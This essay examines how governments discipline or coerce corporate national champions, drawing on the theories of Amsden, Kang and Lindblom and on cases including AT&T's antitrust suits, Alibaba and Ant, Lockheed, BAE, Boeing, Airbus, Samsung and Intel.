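The power to investigate is the ability to find out what a company has done without taking its word for it. Officials need the legal right to demand documents and enough expertise to understand them.

The power to punish is the ability to make breaking a rule cost more than it earns. Suppose a practice earns a company $3 billion and a regulator has a one in four chance of proving it. Only a fine above $12 billion would deter the company. Officials who would never impose such a fine, because they fear damaging a company they need, lack this power even if the law grants it.

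The power to restructure is the ability to change the company itself, by making it sell a division, open its network to rivals or leave a line of business. Using this power requires somebody who knows the company well enough to decide what to change.

A government's power to replace a company depends on how quickly and cheaply it could replace what the company supplies. Governments seldom use this power, but a company is more likely to give way over a fine or a document request if it knows the government is its biggest customer and could leave.

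Officials can use all four powers to coerce a company as well as to discipline it, and the size of a penalty does not show which they are doing. Better evidence is whether the rule existed before the company broke it, and whether rivals that did the same thing get the same treatment. Coercion is harder when an independent judge can overturn the penalty. If the pressure ends once the company complies, that also suggests discipline.

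### Three theories of when discipline fails

General Park Chung Hee, who seized power in South Korea in 1961, gave a few big business groups, including Samsung, cheap loans and protection from imports. Many other governments did the same for favoured companies. The economist Alice Amsden's *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) argues that South Korea industrialised more successfully because it demanded strict performance standards in return, whereas Turkey and India mostly gave subsidies without such standards. The American Prospect's *East Asia's Challenge* (1990) makes the same argument, saying that every state that industrialised successfully disciplined its workers, but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also disciplined business.

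The standard was often exports. According to the Lowy Institute interview *How Asia Works Part II*, Korean firms had to file their export returns every month. Exports are a good test because a company cannot lobby foreign customers and its government cannot order them to buy. Park also controlled the banks, so he could cut off credit to a firm that failed. Malaysia's carmaker Proton and Indonesia's aircraft maker IPTN faced no such test. According to the interview, their performance was lousy by Korean standards, though both countries learned something.

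In Amsden's account, discipline fails when officials give support without a measurable condition or cannot withdraw that support. UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, calls the successful arrangement a "reciprocal control mechanism", a term that suggests any ministry could copy it. But *Directed Development with Big Conglomerates* argues that Park's strategy was extremely risky and worked because of his own ability to monitor business. The same conditions might have achieved little under a less attentive ruler.

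The political scientist David Kang thinks this picture of Korea is too favorable. In *Bad Loans to Good Friends* (Kang, 2002), he argues that companies made extensive payments to politicians throughout the years of fast growth, and that political considerations dominated economic policy. Kang recalls in *Crony Capitalism* that two former presidents later went to prison.

Kang explains how Korea grew anyway by describing the state and the business groups as mutual hostages. Park could ruin any group by calling in its loans, but there were only a few groups, and he needed them for growth. Since each side could hurt the other badly, neither took too much. In this theory, a government and a champion in this position will settle their disputes with mild bargains. If the company can hurt the state more than the state can hurt it, the state stops disciplining it. When the state can hurt the company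 with little harm to itself, officials can coerce the company because nothing in the relationship keeps them within the rules.

In 1977 the American political scientist Charles Lindblom wrote more broadly about the "privileged position of business" in market democracies. Voters hold governments responsible for jobs and growth, but private managers decide whether to invest, and officials cannot order them to. A recent example, from Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business*, is Elon Musk's dealings with the German state of Brandenburg, where Tesla opened a factory under a social democratic government.

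Lindblom later compared the market to a prison. As Farrelly (2007) explains in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, many reforms automatically bring punishment through unemployment or a sluggish economy. Nobody has to lobby or make a threat. Discipline is therefore likely to fail when it would discourage managers from investing, especially when the economy is weak. It should be easier to punish one company if its rivals will pick up the business. One objection is that companies want different things, so a rule that discourages one may attract investment from another.

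### The 1949 suit and the Pentagon's letter

AT&T was an unusual champion because the government's acceptance of its monopoly had little to do with foreign competition. Officials accepted the monopoly in 1913 because they thought a single regulated network would be more efficient, and later continued to accept it because the military relied on AT&T. By the mid-1950s AT&T controlled 98 per cent of the country's long-distance facilities and 85 per cent of its local ones. Its local companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, an AT&T subsidiary that made more than 90 per cent of American telephone equipment. AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor. Together these companies made up the Bell System.

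In January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T under the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies. According to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit*, the department wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric, which would be split into three companies. It also wanted AT&T to take competing bids for the equipment it bought and license its patents to anyone who applied.

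In February 1952 the president of AT&T's Bell Labs asked the defence secretary to help get the case suspended until the Korean War ended. AT&T was building missiles and running Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and would soon work on the country's air defence system. Sources disagree about the result. Judge Harold Greene, who presided over a later case against AT&T and reviewed this history, wrote that the attorney general refused. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, say that AT&T got the suspension. Either way, the court's file contains nothing between the autumn of 1951 and April 1953.

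The Eisenhower administration was friendlier. Greene (1982), in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*, quotes a memorandum by AT&T's chief lawyer about a private talk with Attorney General Herbert Brownell at a West Virginia resort in June 1953. Brownell reportedly said that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case" and suggested that AT&T look for practices it could give up "with no real injury" to its business. The defence secretary, Charles Wilson, then sent Brownell a letter that AT&T had prepared, warning that splitting off Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of the Nation".

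The Justice Department also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated telephone companies, for its opinion. A staff lawyer drafted a reply admitting that the FCC did not know whether Western Electric's prices were as low as competition would have made them. Another paragraph of the draft hinted that the agency lacked the resources to use its powers. The commissioners removed both passages, and the FCC told the Justice Department that it saw no need for a break-up.

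In June 1954 AT&T sent the Justice Department a list of concessions it could accept, and in January 1956 the two sides signed a consent decree, a settlement that a court makes binding. AT&T kept Western Electric but agreed to stay out of every business except regulated communications and to license its patents. The judge approved the decree after a brief hearing. Three years later a House subcommittee called it "devoid of merit".

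Kang's theory fits this outcome well. The government could threaten a break-up, AT&T could plausibly claim that a break-up would damage national defence, and they settled on terms that AT&T had largely written. Amsden's explanation fits too, since the FCC was supposed to grant the monopoly in return for reasonable prices but could not tell whether AT&T's prices were reasonable. Lindblom's explanation is harder to test here. Officials may well have worried about AT&T's hundreds of thousands of employees and shareholders, but the surviving letters are about missiles and national security.

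### What the patents did

The licensing condition mattered more than anyone in the negotiations seems to have expected. It let almost any company use 7,820 patents for free, 1.3 per cent of all those in force in the United States, though AT&T could still charge reasonable royalties on later patents.

Watzinger and colleagues measured the effect by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's, since an inventor who builds on an earlier patent has to cite it. They compared each Bell patent with others from the same year and field of technology that had been cited equally often before the lawsuit. Citations of the two groups followed the same trend until 1954. Citations of the Bell patents then rose above the others, and over five years they were 17 per cent higher, or about 1,000 extra citations. The increase was 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors, compared with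 about 6 per cent among large, established companies.

The rise began in 1955, a year before the decree, but AT&T had offered to license its patents in 1954, so companies could see the change coming. It is less clear how much they gained from free access, because AT&T already licensed its patents fairly willingly, at 1 to 6 per cent of the sales price. Small firms may have benefited most because they no longer had to bargain with a much larger company.

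None of the increase came in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit targeted. Watzinger and colleagues found the same in their published version (2020). Rivals could now copy Western Electric's designs for free, but the main buyers of telephone equipment were AT&T's own local companies, which kept buying from Western Electric. In electronics and other fields, AT&T was not the customer, and the decree kept it from becoming a competitor. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore later credited the 1949 suit with helping to start the independent chip industry.

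So the decree greatly helped American innovation but did very little to discipline AT&T, which was still excluding rivals from its own market. A government that judged the decree only by its economic benefits would miss this exclusion.

### The second attempt

AT&T's monopoly began to weaken in the late 1960s. In 1968 the FCC ruled that customers could attach other companies' equipment to the network, and a year later it let a small firm called MCI sell private lines between St Louis and Chicago. MCI soon wanted to offer ordinary long-distance calls, which required connecting to AT&T's local exchanges. AT&T resisted, and MCI complained widely.

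In *The AT&T Case* (Kauper, 2009), Thomas Kauper, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division at the time, recalls FCC officials telling him privately that AT&T was "unregulatable" and that the only people who fully understood it worked there. He struggled to hire economists because so many had ties to Bell Labs. But MCI had evidence to offer, and even some managers of AT&T's local companies complained to him that they could not connect outside manufacturers' equipment.

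The department sued again on 20 November 1974, asking for a break-up of AT&T that included the sale of its local companies. President Nixon had resigned over the Watergate scandal three months earlier, and the new attorney general, William Saxbe, wanted to restore confidence in his department. Before AT&T's lawyers had made their case, he told them he would sue. This surprised both the lawyers and Kauper, who had promised them a hearing.

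The trial began in January 1981, days before Ronald Reagan became president. Most of his cabinet wanted to drop the case. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"* recounts that Commerce Department officials thought the country needed an intact AT&T because Japan's telecommunications industry was flourishing and the American trade deficit was growing. This was the same argument that is now made about the race with China. A task force from several departments, not including Justice, formally recommended that Reagan order the case dismissed.

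The Pentagon objected as it had in the 1950s, again with AT&T's help. Its study concluded that national defence needed the Bell System to remain a regulated monopoly. AT&T offered the study as evidence, so Judge Greene held a hearing on its origins. Greene (1981), in *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co*, found that the Pentagon had relied almost entirely on AT&T for the technical parts. The company had supplied a box of materials and was the only private party to review the draft. Nobody at the agency that wrote the study seemed able to check the data. The agency's top lawyer testified that it had no information of its own about how AT&T planned its network.

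Greene blamed the Pentagon for this rather than AT&T, which had only answered a request. He called the officials' conduct "direct cooperation with a defendant" in the government's own lawsuit. He admitted the study as evidence because the Pentagon had held the same view since at least 1956 and would have expressed it anyway. But he gave it less weight than an independent study.

William Baxter, a Stanford law professor who had just taken over the antitrust division, refused to drop the case and vowed to "litigate it to the eyeballs" (quoted in Time's *The Justice Department ends its antitrust cases with AT&T and IBM*). He had also turned down a weaker settlement that his predecessor had nearly accepted. In September 1981 Greene rejected AT&T's request to throw the case out, writing that the evidence showed the company had broken the law in many ways over a long period. AT&T called about 250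 witnesses to rebut the evidence, but its managers now expected to lose.

They settled in January 1982. AT&T agreed to part with its 22 local companies, about two thirds of its assets, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *AT&T Breakup*. It kept Western Electric, Bell Labs and the long-distance business, and gained the right to sell computers. Charles Brown, its chairman, later said in an interview published by Columbia Business School that he might have accepted milder terms to save the rest of the Bell System, but he thought Baxter, Baxter's successor or Congress would then have demanded another change within a few years.

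### Why the break-up happened the second time

The Pentagon took nearly the same position in both cases, so its dependence on AT&T cannot by itself explain why one case failed and the other succeeded.

| | 1949–56 | 1974–82 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Against a break-up | Against a break-up |
| Rival suppliers | None of any size | MCI in long distance, other makers in telephones |
| Prosecutor | Brownell looked for a way out | Baxter refused to drop the case |
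| Court | One brief hearing on the settlement | A year of trial, then seven months reviewing the settlement |

Rivals made a break-up easier to imagine. In 1949 the government was asking the country to trust that competition would work in an industry that had almost none. By 1981 MCI was carrying long-distance calls, and the network had not collapsed. Rivals also had money at stake, so they kept complaining, lobbied Congress and brought their own lawsuits. Lindblom's theory does not easily account for rivals, because the break-up threatened AT&T's investments but promised new ones for MCI and for companies that made telephones. Officials who cared about growth could reasonably have taken either side.

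Greene never had to use his power to order a break-up, but his public hearings made it risky for the White House to intervene. Kauper says that James Baker, Reagan's chief of staff, feared the political fallout of dismissing the case so soon after Watergate. Once Greene had ruled that the government's evidence was strong, dismissing the case would have looked much worse. Greene also refused to let the two sides avoid the Tunney Act, a 1974 law that requires judges to check whether antitrust settlements serve the public. He cited the secret dealings of the 1950s as a reason to examine the settlement closely.

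Luck played a larger part in the AT&T case than a theory of discipline would suggest. Kauper writes that Reagan's attorney general, William French Smith, had withdrawn from the case and would probably have dropped it if he had been free to. The Federal Judicial Center says instead that Smith backed Baxter. History of Computer Communications' *The AT&T Settlement* supports Kauper on the withdrawal, saying that both of Baxter's superiors stood aside because of conflicts of interest. The case might have produced nothing under a different antitrust chief, even with the same court and the same rivals.

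Kang's theory needs amending to explain the AT&T case. He contrasts a coherent Korean state with a fractured Philippine one that powerful families could plunder. The American government was badly divided in 1981, but the division helped it discipline AT&T. The Pentagon was in effect too dependent on AT&T to challenge it, but Baxter and Greene were not, and neither took orders from the defence secretary.

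The remedy was also less disruptive for the Pentagon than its study implied. After the split, the same engineers ran the same exchanges under different owners. The decree required the local companies to set up a single point of contact for national security and emergencies, and it required AT&T to keep giving them research and manufacturing support until September 1987. The Pentagon would have had a far stronger case if it had needed to replace AT&T altogether.

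People still disagree about how much the break-up achieved. Local calls became more expensive, and customers were less satisfied with the service. Kauper, who filed the case and so is not neutral, argues that long-distance prices fell over the next decade and that new technology arrived sooner. But he admits he does not know whether a milder remedy would have worked as well. Several of the companies created by the break-up later merged, and one of them bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

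### Alibaba and Ant

China's government disciplined Alibaba, the country's biggest online retailer, without a trial. On 24 October 2020 its founder, Jack Ma, told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks thought like pawnshops and that regulators were stifling innovation. His financial company, Ant, which runs the payment app Alipay, was about to sell roughly $34 billion of shares in what would have been the largest offering ever. On 2 November four regulators summoned him. The next day, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale. Xi Jinping reportedly made the decision himself.

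In December the market regulator began investigating Alibaba's practice of making merchants choose between its platform and its rivals'. In April 2021 it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4 per cent of its 2019 sales in China. The central bank ordered Ant to become a financial holding company, which would have to meet rules much like a bank's. Ma mostly disappeared from public life, and in 2023 he gave up control of Ant.

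Much of this looks like discipline. China's antimonopoly law had been in force since 2008, and Alibaba's competitor JD.com had complained about exclusive deals for years. Six months after fining Alibaba, the regulator fined Meituan, a food delivery company, 3 per cent of its sales for the same practice. The worries about Ant were also serious. For every 100 yuan borrowed through its apps, Ant put up about 2 yuan of its own, and banks and investors funded the rest. On the day regulators summoned Ma, they published draft rules that would have required 30 yuan for loans made jointly with banks. A regulator in any country might have wanted to settle how much Ant had to put up before the public bought shares.

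The timing is much harder to defend. Regulators had approved the share sale in October, knowing how Ant lent money, then stopped it ten days after the speech. They had also tolerated exclusive deals with merchants for years. Other companies could conclude that they should stop making such deals or that they should stop criticising officials, and the second lesson was probably clearer.

Alibaba's behaviour afterwards suggests that it feared more than legal penalties. It publicly accepted the fine and thanked the regulator, whereas AT&T had fought for seven years. In September 2021, after Xi called for "common prosperity", Alibaba promised to spend 100 billion yuan on that goal by 2025. No law required this spending, which was more than five times the fine. Some of the money would go to things the company might have paid for anyway, such as technology and help for small businesses, but it is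 hard to believe Alibaba would have made the promise in 2019.

A state that can punish anyone can therefore discipline and coerce a company at the same time. The fine was mostly discipline, the pledge was mostly coercion, and the halted share sale was some of each. The company cannot separate the two, because no independent judge will tell it which demands it may refuse, so it has every reason to obey them all. That makes the state look extremely strong, but it weakens the general rule, since companies put their effort into guessing what the leadership wants.

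Substitutes made the crackdown on Alibaba easier for Beijing, as they had made the AT&T case easier for Washington. Shoppers could go to JD.com or Pinduoduo, and Tencent ran the other big payment app. Kang's theory predicts coercion when the state can hurt a company and expects little harm in return. Amsden's theory fits less well. Developing Economics' *The economist who exposed the hypocrisy of the free market* (2025) applies her idea of discipline to China's industrial policy, and the idea may well describe subsidised manufacturers that had to compete abroad. But Alibaba's troubles began with a speech rather than a missed target.

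### The bill, and the return to favour

Alibaba's shares fell by 13 per cent on the day the antitrust investigation became public, reducing its market value by about $90 billion, more than 30 times the eventual fine. Two years after Ma's speech, the shares had lost about four fifths of their value. The crackdown does not explain all of this fall, because Alibaba also faced China's strict Covid lockdowns, higher American interest rates and tougher competition from Pinduoduo during the same period. Ant bought back some of its shares in 2023 at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of what investors had expected in 2020.

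Not all of the lost value was a loss to China. Some of Ant's worth came from earning fees on loans while banks carried the risk, and some of Alibaba's came from merchants who had no choice. The rules were meant to remove that value. The real loss, which nobody can count directly, is the companies people did not start and the investments they did not make because they could not tell what might lead the state to act against them.

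Chinese officials behaved as though the crackdown had done serious harm. Growth was disappointing after the lockdowns ended, and in July 2023 the leadership issued a 31-point plan to win back private business. That same month regulators closed the Ant case with a fine of 7.1 billion yuan. In August 2024 the market regulator declared that Alibaba had completed three years of "rectification" and had stopped its exclusive deals. In February 2025 Ma sat in the front row when Xi met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing. A week later Alibaba said it would invest 380 billion yuan in computing and AI over three years.

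Lindblom wrote about democracies, but his theory explains this return better than either of the others. Xi does not face voters, yet he too needs growth and cannot frighten private managers into investing. The punishment Lindblom described came slowly, so officials carried out the crackdown before they saw the harm it did. By then they also wanted Alibaba for AI, where regulators were already being lenient. Beijing's need for private investment had changed far more than the law had. The ban on abusing a dominant position was in force during the years when Alibaba's exclusive deals went unpunished, when the company was fined, and when Beijing reconciled with it.

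## Aerospace and semiconductor champions

Beijing punished Alibaba and later welcomed it back without explaining either decision to a judge. Democratic governments usually have to give a reason when they spare a company, and they have given a wide range of reasons for sparing aircraft and chip makers. Many of these companies sell to the military, employ tens of thousands of people and compete with only a few firms worldwide, so their governments badly want them to succeed.

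### Lockheed's guarantee and Lockheed's bribes

Lockheed nearly ran out of money in 1971. It had lost heavily on a military transport plane and put $900 million into the TriStar, a new airliner whose engine maker, Rolls-Royce, had just gone bankrupt. President Nixon asked Congress to guarantee $250 million of Lockheed's bank loans. The House agreed by 192 votes to 189, according to Time's *The Lockheed Bailout Battle*, and the Senate by a single vote.

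The Pentagon did little to help the case. Time reported that David Packard, its second most senior official, argued half-heartedly that the threat to jobs made Lockheed special, and warned the Senate against a precedent of helping "any company that gets into trouble". The TriStar was a civilian aircraft, so it was hard to claim that the country's defence depended on it.

Lockheed's guaranteed borrowing peaked at $245 million in 1974, and the company ended the guarantee early, in October 1977. The fees and interest earned the Treasury about $30 million after expenses, according to *Implementation of the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (Staats, 1978). Lockheed had assumed in its accounts that it would sell 300 TriStars, but it stopped production after 250 and left the airliner business.

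In August 1975 Lockheed's chairman, Daniel Haughton, appeared before the Senate committee that oversaw the guarantee. The hearing revealed that the company had paid at least $22 million in bribes to foreign officials and political organisations over five years. Haughton admitted that some of the payments were meant to sell TriStars, the aircraft for which the government was backing loans.

Both the 1971 law and the loan agreement gave the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, the right to inspect Lockheed's books. When the GAO asked who had received the money, Lockheed replied that it did not consider answering "advisable or prudent." Elmer Staats, who ran the GAO, told the Senate that his office had no subpoena power and so no direct way to enforce its rights (Staats (1976), in *GAO Report on Emergency Loan Guarantee Act*).

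The guarantee also gave the government a reason not to press Lockheed too hard. Lockheed expected almost $4 billion in foreign sales between 1975 and 1979 and needed them to repay its loans. Staats warned that the investigations could hurt those sales and upset the company's forecasts. If Lockheed had then defaulted, the Treasury would have had to pay the banks.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, had guaranteed nothing and did have subpoena power. When it went to court, Lockheed's lawyers conceded that they had no valid legal ground for refusing to produce the documents, but argued that publishing the names in them would hurt the company and American foreign relations. The State Department said it did not want to shield any company from the consequences of illegal conduct and asked only that the SEC not disclose certain names too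 early. National security concerns delayed the publicity but did not stop the investigation. Judge Pratt (1975), in *Securities Exch. Com'n v. Lockheed Aircraft Corp*, ordered Lockheed to produce the documents and required the SEC to give other agencies ten days' notice before passing them on.

Haughton and Lockheed's president, Carl Kotchian, resigned in February 1976. That same month Japan, whose former prime minister had taken Lockheed's money, dropped tentative plans to buy $650 million of Lockheed patrol planes, according to Time. Lockheed later pleaded guilty to listing bribes as "marketing costs" (EBSCO's *Lockheed Is Implicated in Bribing Foreign Officials*). No American law specifically banned bribing foreign officials, so Congress passed one, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. The law may have been the scandal's most important result, because it bound every American company,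 and more than 400 of them had by then admitted to questionable payments abroad.

Lockheed broke the new law as well. In 1995 it admitted paying $1 million to a member of the Egyptian parliament to help it sell three transport planes. Its $24.8 million penalty was by far the largest under the act at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lockheed Agrees to Pay Record Fine* (1995). One of its former executives fled to Syria and later served 18 months in prison. Less than two months after the plea, Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta to form Lockheed Martin, now the largest American defence contractor.

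### BAE and the Saudi threat

BAE Systems is Britain's main arms maker. The British government owns a special share in it that prevents a foreign takeover, and ministers have helped sell its aircraft. The biggest of these sales was Al-Yamamah, a series of contracts with Saudi Arabia that began in 1985 and earned the company more than £40 billion.

In 2004 Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) began investigating whether BAE had bribed Saudi officials to win this business. When investigators tried to get Swiss bank records in 2006, Saudi representatives threatened to stop sharing intelligence on terrorism and to end talks about buying BAE's Typhoon fighters. The SFO's director, Robert Wardle, stopped the inquiry that December.

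Wardle said he acted to protect national and international security, after the British ambassador in Riyadh told him that lives were at risk. He may well have meant it, since suicide bombers had killed 52 people in London the year before. But Britain had signed an international convention that forbids prosecutors in bribery cases from considering the national economic interest or relations with another country. An official who only wanted to save the Typhoon order would have had to cite security too, so his stated reason is weak evidence of how much the order mattered.

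Two campaign groups took Wardle to court. In April 2008 the High Court ruled that he had unlawfully given in to a threat. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously reversed that ruling in July. The judges held that the law let a prosecutor weigh a risk to life against the case for continuing the inquiry, and that Wardle had done so. They did not decide whether stopping it was wise. One of them, Baroness Hale, made clear that she disliked the result.

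American prosecutors carried on, because BAE did business in the United States and had told the US government that it followed anti-bribery rules. In 2010 BAE pleaded guilty to making false statements about its compliance and paid $400 million. It also agreed to pay £30 million in Britain over its accounting records in Tanzania. BAE did not plead guilty to bribery in either case, which mattered because European rules generally required governments to bar companies convicted of corruption from public contracts.

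In the year after the plea, the American government awarded BAE contracts worth more than $6 billion, about 15 times what BAE had paid in the American case. *FCPA Sanctions Too Big to Debar* argues that officials avoid excluding such companies because the government depends on a few large suppliers, and because officials fear job losses and fewer bidders for the next contract.

### Boeing after the merger

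Boeing has received large military orders, generous state tax breaks and help from the Export-Import Bank, the federal agency that finances foreign purchases of American exports. The bank has helped Boeing so much that critics call it "Boeing's Bank". In 1997 Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, the only other American company still making large airliners. The Federal Trade Commission approved the merger because it thought McDonnell Douglas's airliners no longer offered real competition. It added that the wish for a national champion did not explain its decision and that only Congress could allow an anticompetitive merger for that reason. The merger left the federal government with no domestic alternative to Boeing for large airliners.

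The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the government agency that decides whether aircraft are safe to fly, had also come to rely on Boeing, and let the company's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software that Boeing had changed pushed the nose down and the pilots could not recover. The FAA grounded the MAX after China and most other countries had already done so. The FAA's grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing many times more than any fine.

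In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, because two employees had misled the FAA about the software. On the same day it filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which it would drop the charge after three years if Boeing complied with its terms. Boeing admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. Prosecutors charged only one person, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

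Two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the Justice Department was due to end, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. In May 2024 the department declared that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024. A new administration then had to choose between a trial and another deal, and in May 2025 it signed a non-prosecution agreement, which spared Boeing a conviction.

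Boeing promised to pay or invest another $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant, according to Fortune (2025). About $455 million of this was to improve its own safety and quality, which an aircraft maker should do anyway. Boeing committed about $3.6 billion across both agreements, but the criminal fines were only $487 million, or half a per cent of its 2018 sales.

O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" to keep the flying public safe but that he had no authority to reject it. The victims' families lost their appeal in March 2026. The Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement, so there was nothing left to challenge. It also held that the law on victims' rights gave it no power to decide whether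 the dismissal was in the public interest.

The families' lawyer complained that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026, *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*). The appeal judges therefore never decided whether either agreement was good enough, and Boeing's breach helped protect the first one from review. In April the families asked the full court to hear the case (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

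Prosecutors justified the 2025 deal by citing the risk of losing at trial and the value of getting money and safety measures sooner. They did not say that the country needed Boeing. President Trump's choice of Boeing two months earlier to build the Air Force's next fighter could have influenced the deal, but prosecutors also make such deals with companies that don't build fighters.

### Airbus and its owners

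The French, German and Spanish governments together own about a quarter of Airbus. They and Britain, where Airbus makes its wings, have lent the company money to develop new aircraft on terms no bank would offer, since it repays the loans only if the aircraft sell. In 2016 Airbus told British officials that it had failed to declare some of the agents it used to win orders. Investigators found that it had paid middlemen to bribe officials and airline executives in many countries.

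In January 2020 Airbus agreed to pay €3.6 billion to France, Britain and the United States. The payment was about 5 per cent of its sales the previous year, a larger share than China fined Alibaba, and turned Airbus's annual profit into a loss. A conviction could have made Airbus lose public contracts, but none of the three governments sought one. They gave the company credit for reporting itself, cooperating and replacing its senior managers.

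France's position was unusual because it owned about 11 per cent of the company it was fining. It collected €2.1 billion as a prosecutor and bore roughly €0.4 billion of the total cost as a shareholder. A fine is therefore the easiest penalty for a state to impose on a company it partly owns, since the state keeps the whole fine and loses only its share of the company's money. Safety rules bring in no money, so the conflict of interest that people fear from a government stake in OpenAI would be much stronger over safety rules than over fines.

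France may also have wanted to act before the Americans did, since a government that can't prevent a champion's punishment may prefer to carry it out itself. In 2014 the French engineering company Alstom agreed to pay the United States a $772 million fine for bribery. Two years later, France passed a law that let its own prosecutors make similar deals, and Airbus was by far the largest company to use it.

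There is some evidence that Washington is harder on foreign companies. *Severity of US sanctions against foreign firms*, which covers American foreign-bribery cases from 1978 to 2019, finds that foreign firms paid more than domestic ones, after adjustment for other factors that affect penalties. But the foreign firms prosecuted may have committed worse offences in ways the adjustments miss. In *The Political Economy of Anti-Bribery Enforcement*, Cohen and Li (2024) found that cases against foreign firms became over 21 per cent more likely before Senate elections, with no matching rise for American multinationals in the same states, and that these pre-election cases tended to be weaker. This pattern is harder to explain by worse offences, because the severity of a company's offences should not depend on the timing of Senate elections.

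### Sematech

Chipmakers more often cause governments problems by falling behind than by breaking the law. In the mid-1980s, Japanese companies overtook American ones in world chip sales. In 1987, fourteen American chipmakers, including Intel, formed a research consortium called Sematech. The Pentagon paid about $100 million a year, roughly half of the consortium's costs, officially to keep American weapons from depending on foreign chips.

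American companies retook the lead in chips in 1993, and supporters of industrial policy often give Sematech the credit. But over the same years Japan agreed to open its market to American chips, Korean companies undercut Japanese ones on memory chips, and demand for Intel's processors boomed. Sematech also had clear failures. It spent heavily to save GCA, an American maker of the machines that print circuits onto chips, but GCA closed in 1993 anyway.

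In 1996 the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared Sematech's members with other American chipmakers and estimated that joining led members to cut their own research spending by about 9 per cent, or $300 million a year in total. If the members were sharing work that each had previously done alone, Sematech was efficient. But a project that saved its members $300 million a year probably didn't need $100 million a year from the Pentagon. Irwin and Klenow did not measure the benefit to suppliers of chipmaking machines, which Sematech increasingly tried to help.

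Sematech is the best example in this section of government support that ended. Congress approved the money one year at a time, the GAO audited the results, and three members left because they thought membership was not worth the fees. In 1994 its board decided to stop taking federal money after 1996. By then the government had spent about $850 million. Ending the support was easy because the members were profitable again and none of them needed the subsidy to survive.

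### Samsung's heir

South Korea's government helped build Samsung, which now makes a large share of the world's memory chips and accounts for around a fifth of the country's exports. Lee Jae-yong, the founder's grandson, bribed a confidante of President Park Geun-hye while seeking government support for a merger that tightened his control of the group. Mass protests over the wider scandal helped remove Park from office, and in August 2017 a court sentenced Lee to five years in prison.

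An appeal court released Lee after almost a year in prison, but the Supreme Court ordered a new trial, and in January 2021 a court sent him back to finish a two-and-a-half-year sentence. Business groups, including the American Chamber of Commerce in Korea, then asked the government to free him because of global competition in chips. That August, after he had served about 18 months in total, the justice ministry paroled him, citing the economy and the pandemic. A year later a new president pardoned him so that he could help the country through an economic crisis.

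This was a version of the race argument, and it probably worked, since two presidents from opposing parties accepted it. But it may not have been true. Samsung had record sales in 2021, although Lee spent more than half of the year in prison. The company announced a $17 billion chip factory in Texas three months after his release, but it had been negotiating over sites while he was still in prison.

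Lee spent a year and a half in prison, longer than any top executive of Lockheed, BAE or Airbus served for bribery. The courts applied the law to him, and politicians then shortened his sentence. Park, who did not run a company, spent almost five years in prison before her own pardon. Lee's father, who ran Samsung before him, received two presidential pardons and never went to prison.

### Intel, from grants to shares

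Intel is the only American company that makes the most advanced kinds of processor at home, but by 2024 it had fallen well behind TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's best chips. In November 2024 the Biden administration finalised a CHIPS Act grant of up to $7.9 billion for Intel's factories. Intel was also due to receive up to $3 billion to make chips for the military. The company lost $18.8 billion in 2024 and has delayed the opening of its new Ohio factory until the end of the decade or later.

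The grant came with the kind of conditions that Amsden thought made Korean industrial policy work. The Commerce Department would pay Intel in stages as it built factories and started production, and could take money back or claim a share of unexpectedly high profits. By August 2025, Intel had received $2.2 billion.

On 7 August 2025 President Trump demanded that Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in Chinese companies. Tan went to see him, and on 22 August the two sides announced that the government would take 9.9 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion, all of which Intel was already due to receive in grants and military funding. Trump then praised Tan. Officials did not identify any law that Tan had broken, and they did not demand shares from TSMC or Samsung, which had also won CHIPS Act grants. This was coercion by the test of whether a general rule lay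 behind the threat.

| | 2024 grant | 2025 share deal |
|---|---|---|
| What taxpayers get | New factories, and a share of very high profits | 433 million shares |
| When Intel is paid | As it meets targets | $5.7 billion at once |
| If Intel fails to build | The government can withhold money or take it back | The shares may lose value |
| If Intel sells control of its factories | Needs official consent | The government can buy another 5 per cent cheaply |

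The government got Intel shares for grant money it had already promised. It paid $20.47 a share when the market price was nearly $25, and by the end of 2025 the price was about $37. SoftBank and Nvidia also invested in Intel, with Nvidia putting in $5 billion. But the government gave up most of its power to enforce the grant's original purpose. The shares come with no board seat, and officials agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. Intel's share price might rise if it cancelled a factory to save money.

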